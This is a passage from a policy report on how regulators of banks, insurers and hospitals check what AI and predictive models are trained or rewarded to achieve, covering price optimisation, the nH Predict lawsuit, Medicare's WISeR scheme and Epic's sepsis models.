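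The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for AI risk at all financial institutions. The guidelines would cover generative AI and agents, which the US agencies left out, and make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing them. The proposals also covered fairness. A fairness review can uncover a bad label if the label disadvantages a group that reviewers monitor, as the cost label did in health care. It would probably miss the twelve-month label unless reviewers compared permanent employees with contract workers.

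India has concentrated on credit models. The Reserve Bank of India's August 2024 draft called for a board-approved policy, independent validation, and model outcomes that are consistent, unbiased, explainable and verifiable. But the loan bank's model could be consistent, explainable and easy to verify against first-year defaults, and still pick the wrong borrowers.

None of the four appears to require an independent reviewer to judge whether a label or reward function is a fair substitute for the model's purpose. Their wording still affects how likely someone is to raise the question. A validator who reads the PRA's two statements side by side will see it, whereas one using the 2026 US text has to think of it unprompted.

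### The case for flexibility and the case against

The US agencies argue mainly that banks differ, so a practice that suits one may be useless at another that uses a similar model for a different purpose. The OCC (2026), announcing the April guidance, presented it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. The change could even help banks oversee their models' objectives. The old guidance required a bank to review every model at least once a year, including many that hardly mattered. Without that requirement, a bank could give its validators time to study the labels of the few models used to decide who gets credit. It could also, with little effort, adopt the old guidance's sentence on proxies as its own policy.

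Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators have signalled that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but insists that banks must still face the risks. Detailed rules for the AI agents of early 2025, for example, would already look dated. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools to check that these systems operate safely, even without new rules.

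Examiners do seem to be using them. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in October. The regulators asked what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. The reported questions cover what an agent can do, but not what it has been trained or told to achieve.

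The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about AI agents. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This is weak support for the criticism, because there were few generative systems to sue over in 2021 and the figure does not show how many lawsuits involved banks or badly chosen objectives.

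A better argument is that the new guidance weakens the people who have to challenge models inside the bank. Effective challenge requires influence, as the agencies recognise. Under the old guidance, a validator who disliked the twelve-month label could tell the head of lending that supervisors expected the bank to justify its proxies. The validator can now offer only a professional opinion, against a model that is accurate, profitable in its first year and popular with the people who use it. A bank with a strong risk function will listen anyway, so guidance matters most at banks where that function is weak, and those banks have the least to fear from ignoring the new guidance.

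Politicians have taken up parts of the dispute. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She cited cyber risk, but the same policies would also affect an examiner who wanted a bank to reconsider a label before losses occurred.

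In April the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have done so. The FDIC has published a separate request, but it is about how the agency examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. In it, the FDIC lists agentic AI among the emerging technologies behind new threats and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments. The joint request would be a natural place to ask banks how they decide that a label, a reward or an instruction matches the purpose of the system that uses it.

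## Insurance: pricing, claims and coverage decisions

In 2014 Maryland's insurance regulator ruled on what a pricing system may optimise for, which bank supervisors have mostly avoided doing. Some insurers had begun to use *price optimisation*, which sets premiums partly by how likely each customer is to leave if the price rises. The regulator told them that they "may not use price optimization to rate policies in Maryland" (Insurance Journal, 2014). It did not claim that the insurers' models were inaccurate, and its objection would have applied even to a model that predicted customers' reactions perfectly.

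The regulator could do this because insurance law already set out a purpose for premiums, with which it could compare the new objective. Maryland forbids unfair discrimination in insurance, which its highest court had defined as treating customers of the same class differently for reasons other than actuarial risk (the expected cost of their claims). US guidance on bank models has no comparable statement of purpose.

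### Two customers with the same risk

An insurer traditionally estimates a customer's claims, then adds its expenses and a margin. Price optimisation also uses the customer's *price elasticity of demand*, or how strongly she reacts to a change in price. US state regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and a white paper by the NAIC (2015) explains that an insurer can use elasticity to charge the highest price that won't make a customer switch. In its simplest form, the system chooses the premium that maximises

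expected profit = (premium − expected cost) × chance of renewal.

In this invented example, Dan and Eve drive the same car equally well, and each costs the insurer an average of $800 a year in claims and expenses. Dan compares quotes every year, while Eve hasn't compared them for ten years.

| Renewal premium | Dan's chance of renewing | Expected profit from Dan | Eve's chance of renewing | Expected profit from Eve |
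|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 90% | $90 | 95% | $95 |
| $1,000 | 40% | $80 | 92% | $184 |
| $1,100 | 15% | $45 | 88% | $264 |

The system charges Dan $900 and Eve $1,100. Claims and expenses take up 89% of Dan's premium but only 73% of Eve's. A validator who checked the predictions of claims and renewals would find both accurate. She would see the problem only by grouping customers by expected cost and comparing their premiums.

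Consumer Reports (2020) counted about 18 states, plus Washington DC, that had acted against price optimisation since 2014. By then, an NAIC task force had listed four practices that it considered inconsistent with state law (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2018): setting rates by a customer's price elasticity, by how likely she is to shop around, by individual adjustments meant to retain her, or by how likely she is to ask questions or complain.

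States enforced this differently. Minnesota told insurers to stop immediately and file corrected rates within 60 days, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2015). Insurance Journal's *Vermont Issues Bulletin on Price Optimization in Personal Lines Ratemaking* (2015) reports that Vermont required every personal insurance filing to disclose whether the company used factors unrelated to risk.

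Disclosure works well when an insurer has a separate elasticity model to disclose. But a machine-learning system trained to maximise profit could learn to charge Eve more because she has been a customer for ten years, without anyone entering an elasticity figure. PropertyCasualty360's *Michigan warns price optimization is not permitted* (2024) gives a test that would still work, because a regulator can apply it to the premiums themselves. In Michigan, a difference in premium between two similar customers is unfair if losses, expenses or other actuarial reasons do not justify it.

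### The UK's limit on renewal prices

The FCA also chose a rule about prices to end *price walking*, in which insurers raise a loyal customer's premium year after year. Since 1 January 2022, home and motor insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would pay as new customers, which the FCA calls the "equivalent new business price". A supervisor can check this by comparing the two prices, without knowing what the pricing model optimises for.

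The rule does not guarantee that loyal customers pay less. If the insurer had to charge Dan and Eve the same premium, it would expect to earn a total of $185 from them at $900 each and $309 at $1,100 each, so it would rather raise Dan's premium than cut Eve's. Competition limits how far it can raise Dan's premium, since most new customers have just compared quotes. The FCA expected insurers to withdraw unsustainably cheap offers to new customers, but still forecast that consumers would save £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion on motor insurance.

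The FCA later evaluated the rule, and its *Premium hikes driven by claims costs* reports that the reforms had the intended effect on the gap between new and existing customers' prices in both markets. According to *FCA focus on retail insurance*, a summary by the law firm HFW, the evaluation found that the reforms were associated with lower overall prices for motor insurance but not for home insurance.

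Fairer Finance, a UK consumer group, objected that the FCA had distanced itself from the idea that the reforms led insurers to reduce cover. It pointed to research cited in the evaluation, which found that the number of "essentials" policies had tripled. Insurers may have had other reasons to sell basic policies, such as rising claims costs. But a firm that can no longer raise a customer's premium can still increase its profit by offering less cover, and comparing prices will not reveal that.

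### General rules on insurers' AI

Regulators have since written broader rules for insurers' AI. Most focus on governance and customer outcomes, so they differ in how well they would catch a premium like Eve's.

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued it by 2025. Under the bulletin, an insurer should maintain a written programme for its AI systems, including those it buys, and make senior managers responsible for it, answering to the board or a board committee. The programme should reduce the risk of adverse consumer outcomes, which the bulletin defines as decisions that harm a consumer in a way that violates existing insurance standards. Eve's premium would be an adverse consumer outcome in Maryland. In a state that never acted against price optimisation, whether it was one would depend on how the regulator reads the law on unfair discrimination.

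The NAIC tested its AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a questionnaire about insurers' use of AI, in 12 states, including Maryland and Vermont, from March to September 2026. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes its four parts, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and their data. States could first ask how much AI an insurer uses and then request more information, according to NAIC minutes (2026).

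Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* quotes a lawyer who said the pilot mainly assesses possible harm to consumers, such as inaccuracy and discrimination, but also covers whether AI could weaken an insurer's finances. Eve's insurer might truthfully answer that its predictions are accurate and its profits healthy. A regulator would learn more by asking what each high-risk pricing system maximises. The NAIC planned to revise the tool and expected to adopt it in November 2026.

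Colorado has gone furthest in regulating discrimination between groups. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. The state's governance regulation has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to health insurers and insurers of private cars since October 2025. It requires an inventory of models, testing, and oversight by the board or a committee. In 2023 the regulator also drafted a detailed test that would have life insurers estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approvals and premiums by race. The draft was not yet final in 2025.

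This kind of test doesn't require access to the model's objective. But it would detect Eve's higher premium only if people in a protected group shop around less than others, and even then it would show only a difference between groups.

New York's Circular Letter 2024-7, which covers underwriting and pricing, comes closer to addressing a system's objective. Insurers should be able to show a rational relationship between the variables they use and the customer's risk, so Eve's insurer would have to explain how ten years of loyalty relates to her likely claims. If a system disproportionately affects a protected group, the insurer must look for a legitimate reason. Even if it finds one, it must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that meets the same business need. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they retrained a health model to predict different labels. An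 insurer that varied only its model's inputs could miss a better label. The letter also makes the board responsible for overseeing all of this.

EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It concerns systems that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it covers pricing for motor and home insurance but not for life and health. EIOPA expects insurers to apply controls in proportion to a system's risk, covering fairness, data, documentation, explainability and human oversight. It suggests that insurers also record the business objective each system serves. If an insurer accurately recorded that objective as "maximise profit from renewals", its supervisor would have reason to question it, particularly since EIOPA had criticised price walking in 2023.

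### When a prediction becomes a target

Health insurers also decide whether to pay for care, and the target of a system used in these decisions can change without anyone altering the model. For example, a tool might predict how many days a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Staff can use the prediction to arrange help at home. If managers then judge staff by how closely stays match the prediction, the prediction becomes a target for when to end payment.

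Suppose the tool predicts 20 days for each of 100 patients and is right on average, because half need 15 days and half need 25. If the insurer stops paying on day 20 and patients leave when payment stops, 50 patients each lose five days of care they needed. The average stay falls to 17.5 days. A new version trained on those stays will predict 17.5 days, and if the insurer stops paying then, the average will fall again.

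The tool would meanwhile appear more accurate to a validator comparing its predictions with recorded stays. Its average error was five days when patients stayed as long as they needed. Once payment stops on day 20, the average error falls to 2.5 days, because half the stays now match the prediction exactly.

### The nH Predict case

In 2023, the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth Group's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare coverage, mainly to older Americans, in return for a payment for each member. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge summarised the families' allegation that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of members' insurance agreements.

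According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Even if the goal applied only to the average, staff would have to offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one to meet it.

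UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for the company's Optum division, who described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and at home. The spokesperson added that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

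No court has decided who is right. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that the judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 the magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against the plaintiffs' claim that members had overpaid for their insurance.

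The insurer's denial and STAT's report could both be accurate. A tool can influence coverage decisions without making them if the staff who decide have a target based on its predictions. Staff targets and records of what happened when someone exceeded them might show whether the tool had this influence, but the model's code would not.

### Decisions about the individual patient

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone, and must reassess the patient first.

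In the earlier example, the plan would have to examine the remaining patients on day 20 and keep paying for those who still needed care. The rule restricts what the insurer may do with the tool's result without changing the tool's label. It could fail if the person reassessing patients also has a target for their average stay. A supervisor could check for this by plotting the number of days between the predicted date and the end of payment. If patients' conditions determined when payment ended, the end dates should be spread out, so a cluster on the predicted day would need an explanation.

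California applies a similar principle to the health plans and insurers it regulates. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software used to review care must use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must also review the software's performance and outcomes periodically, and regulators may inspect it. The law gives little protection to Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans.

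### Paying vendors from averted spending

While it restricts private plans, CMS is testing a scheme in the government-run part of Medicare that pays companies according to the spending they avert. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Six technology companies use AI to review requests for services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as spinal steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment.

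Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a vendor earns money only on refused requests. CMS calculates each payment by taking the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's quality. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, notes that the regional contractors who normally process Medicare claims are instead paid for the cost of their reviews.

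CMS designed several safeguards against wrongful refusals. A clinician must review every refusal, but software can approve a request alone. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the vendor's expense. The vendor receives only one payment per patient for a given service, and loses it if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency also audits decisions, reduces payments for inaccurate ones and may remove a vendor that makes many errors.

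These safeguards reduce the reward for a wrongful refusal, but refusing may still be profitable. A vendor that loses an appeal gets no payment, just as if it had approved the request, though it also bears the handling costs. According to DLA Piper (2026), an appeal is possible only if the provider performs the service and submits a claim. A patient who gives up after a refusal never reaches that stage. The law firm also notes that earlier Medicare audits, in which auditors received a share of what they recovered, led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

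The penalty for poor quality appears small. The EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, found that low scores reduce a vendor's payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a vendor earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and 1,000 justified refusals earn it $100,000. Adding 200 unjustified refusals that also stand would raise this to $120,000, or $108,000 after a 10% penalty. In this example, the possibility of removal from the scheme deters the vendor more than the penalty does.

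Early figures from Texas are hard to interpret. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that vendors initially approved about 62% of requests, rising to 84% after a physician's review. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians reversed about 58% of the initial refusals. In that case, physicians were clearly doing more than confirming refusals, but most first-stage refusals were wrong or made with too little information.

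The best evidence on overall use is a research letter by Neprash and Barnett, published in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they measured the change in use from the two years before the launch to the six months after it, and compared the six states with the others. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services outside the scheme, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

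The vendors' payment formula counts less care as success. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". Some of it may only have been delayed. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. CMS letters also show backlogs, unsent decisions and, at one company, refusal patterns that the agency questioned. Hanson notes that these letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

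CMS could find out by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals, including cases where the patient never resubmitted or appealed. Reviewing a sample of approvals would show how much waste the vendors had let through. The agency already audits vendors against its coverage criteria, so it would mainly need to follow patients for longer and include those who gave up.

Congress may end WISeR first. The Government Accountability Office concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the scheme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate rejected an attempt to repeal it, but a House committee had already approved a bill to bar its funding, and the temporary spending law that kept it running expires on 11 December. CMS has considered expanding the scheme, and a planning document that the EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among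 the possible additions.

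## Hospitals and clinical AI

Hospitals use predictions to decide which patients a doctor should see first, but they get much less outside direction than banks do on how to check those predictions. No US regulator has written an equivalent of the banks' model-risk guidance for hospitals, so a hospital does not have to list its models, have an independent person validate each one, or explain why a vendor's label suits its purpose. Several bodies examine parts of this work instead.

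| Who checks | What they look at | Do they learn the training target? |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the device regulator | Safety and effectiveness of software that counts as a medical device | Often, for the products it reviews |
| Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software | Features of the software and, until the end of 2026, disclosures about predictive tools | In part |
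| Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department | Discrimination against patients | Only if it investigates |
| Joint Commission, a private accreditor | How a hospital governs and monitors its tools | Only if the hospital has asked the vendor |
| The hospital | Whether to buy a tool, when it should alert and whom | If the vendor discloses it |

A sepsis alert shows how much these bodies can all miss. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A hospital therefore wants the alert to find patients whose sepsis the staff have not yet noticed, early enough to help them.

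### What Epic's first model predicted

Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without an FDA review. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labelled patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, pointed out that Epic had in effect trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed would have been labelled as not having it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so when a doctor who suspected sepsis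 ordered them, the score would rise and the prediction would match the label.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first large independent test of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, by a definition closer to the ones that federal health agencies use. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

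With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Alerts covered 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Clinicians gave antibiotics in time anyway in 660 of the 843 cases. The alert might have made a difference in the other 183, or about one in every 38 flagged stays.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested how far the model depended on what clinicians already suspected, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Using 77,582 hospital stays at the same health system, they calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

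| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis patients flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model looked accurate mainly when it could use those orders. The AUC of 0.47 may slightly understate its performance, because patients without sepsis usually had more hours in which to reach a high score. Even allowing for this, the model gave doctors little warning they didn't already have.

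### Epic's reply

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the 2021 study because the researchers had picked a low threshold. Epic said this threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, but not ordinary ward staff, and that each health system has to set its own balance between missed cases and false alarms.

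Epic was right that the hospital decides the threshold. Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. But the AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so that choice did not affect the 0.63. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of cases missed, which was already two thirds.

The company also said that the model was meant to identify harder-to-recognise patients whom staff might otherwise miss, and that in live use it would probably have found 183 of them. That purpose is sensible but hard to reconcile with a label built from patients whom staff had recognised. Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and therefore about the specified objective. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

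### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different kind of model, made of many small decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3, a definition common in clinical research that requires organ damage around the time of a suspected infection.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this version, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. On scores from before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. So the change of model and label did reduce the dependence on doctors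 already suspecting sepsis.

The Sepsis-3 label still depends on what clinicians do. An infection counts as suspected when they order a culture and give antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated counts as not having had sepsis. Once alerts are live, a doctor who responds to one with cultures and antibiotics also helps to create the label that counts the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which suggests that this effect was small at their sites.

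Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, by running the new model for over five months before showing its scores to any clinician. They then compared the scores from 198,494 visits with each of three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients with sepsis | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
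| Sepsis-3 | Research, and the model's own label | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns use thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. A hospital that mainly wants to improve its Medicare quality scores would care about the second row, and one that wants to catch sustained, serious infections might prefer the third, but every customer gets a model trained for the first. For Sepsis-3, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which is often the earliest sign that a doctor is worried. The study still concludes that accuracy did not fall significantly when only predictions from before clinical recognition counted.

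False alarms remain the main complaint at the bedside. Most studies judge a sepsis prediction model by each patient's highest score during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises this method as incomplete because nurses receive alerts one at a time. When every alert is counted, staff at the study's four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more reliable.

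No one has shown that the second version saves lives either. One before-and-after study of the first version reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, but the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness may have added milder cases to the count. Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new version came out, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it and that more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

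### What the device regulator reviews

Whether the FDA reviews software depends mainly on its intended use, meaning what the maker says the product is for. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria for the exemption. The first is that the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it.

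Sepsis alerts fit this last criterion poorly. A nurse who has a few minutes to respond to a score of 37 can't work out why hundreds of decision trees produced it. The FDA's 2022 guidance includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, and in 2024 the agency authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. Critics of the guidance, including the present chairman of the Senate health committee, complained that it added conditions that aren't in the statute.

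The FDA replaced its earlier guidance in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in artificial intelligence. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. Makers of exempt software should still give users clear documentation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A doctor might learn from that documentation that a tool predicts sepsis but not whose definition of sepsis it uses, and no FDA reviewer would have checked the definition.

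The FDA looks more closely at software that does count as a device. The maker has to show how well the output agrees with a reference standard, such as the judgement of physicians who read each patient's chart, and the FDA's public summaries usually name that standard. The standard shows what the software was tested against, which may differ from what it was trained to predict. But a model trained on billing codes would probably do poorly when compared with physicians' judgement, so the test can expose a bad training label even if nobody discloses it.

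The FDA also lets makers agree on some future changes with it in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes the changes it intends to make (such as retraining on data from new patients), how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The plan should specify whether the training label may change, because a maker could change it while keeping the same intended use ("identify patients at risk of sepsis").

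### A disclosure rule that is about to end

The health-record certifier, ONC (2024), gave hospitals a broader source of information by requiring developers of certified record systems to publish "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. From January 2025 a hospital could look up 31 items for each tool, including its intended use, its output, whose data it was trained on, whether it uses race or sex as an input, and how the developer tested its accuracy and fairness. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) mentions that officials nicknamed these requirements the "AI model card".

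Even a complete card could have left out the most useful fact about Epic's first model, which was how Epic decided which past patients had sepsis. None of the 31 items required that explanation. A developer had to describe the tool's output, but "risk of sepsis" would have been an honest answer. The descriptions of the training data and the tests might have prompted a careful reader to ask how sepsis was defined.

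In December 2025 the office proposed to abolish the cards along with more than half of its certification criteria. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* explains that the aim was to reduce costs for developers and providers. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members were among those meant to benefit, asked the office to keep the requirements on decision support unchanged.

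The final rule of 28 October 2026 abolished 14 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but it still removed the model card requirement. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes every source attribute and the duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check which duties they still have to customers, to the FDA and under discrimination law. Once the rule takes effect on 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will have to get it by contract. A large health system can insist on such a clause, but a small rural hospital buying the same record system probably can't.

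### Discrimination and accreditation

Without the cards, hospitals also find it harder to comply with Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The cards listed these inputs, but hospitals must now ask each vendor for them.

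Checking a tool's inputs also misses some of the worst cases. The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, and its bias came from the target it was trained to predict. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool, but someone has to compare patients' outcomes to discover the problem. The rule also doesn't require a hospital to know what target a vendor used.

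The closest equivalent to a model-risk framework for US hospitals is voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. It recommends that hospitals find out how a vendor tested its tool and whether the test patients resemble their own, then keep checking the tool in use. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with playbooks and a voluntary certification.

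A hospital that followed all of this guidance would probably have caught the first Epic model's false alarms, but it might not have found the cause, because the guidance has no specific step for comparing the training label with the tool's purpose. A committee could easily add one by asking the vendor how it decided which past patients had the condition.

The EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to record "what the system is designed to optimise for" in their technical documentation. The duty does not yet apply to medical devices, and the documentation goes to assessors and authorities, so a hospital may never read it. England's National Health Service has safety standards for health software that bind both the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys it. Each must keep a hazard log and appoint a clinician to take responsibility for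 the safety case. This resembles a bank's division between developer and validator, but a poor label will appear in the log only if one of those clinicians considers it a hazard.

### How many hospitals test their tools

In a 2023 national survey, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins, members of larger health systems, and those that built their own models were more likely to test them. In the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, roughly four in five evaluated their models for accuracy and three in four for bias. Some of the increase may come from differences in how the two teams counted hospitals that had tested only some of their models.

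Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports. A hospital that checked the first Epic model against its own billing codes could truthfully report that it had tested the model's accuracy locally, but that test would have repeated Epic's error.

Small hospitals have fewer staff to run a test and too few patients to learn much from one. A hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points. The two smallest hospitals in the Boston study, which Medicare classes as critical access hospitals, had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. Each would need more than three years to collect enough cases, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then. With a margin of ten points, it would take about ten months. Testing for bias takes longer still, because the hospital has to divide its few cases among groups of patients.

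### Tools that write the bill

Hospitals also use AI to draft consultation notes and suggest billing codes. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, billing was one of the fastest-growing uses. The share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024. A hospital may buy such a tool to reduce doctors' typing, make records more accurate or increase its income. The same product can serve all three purposes as long as they don't conflict.

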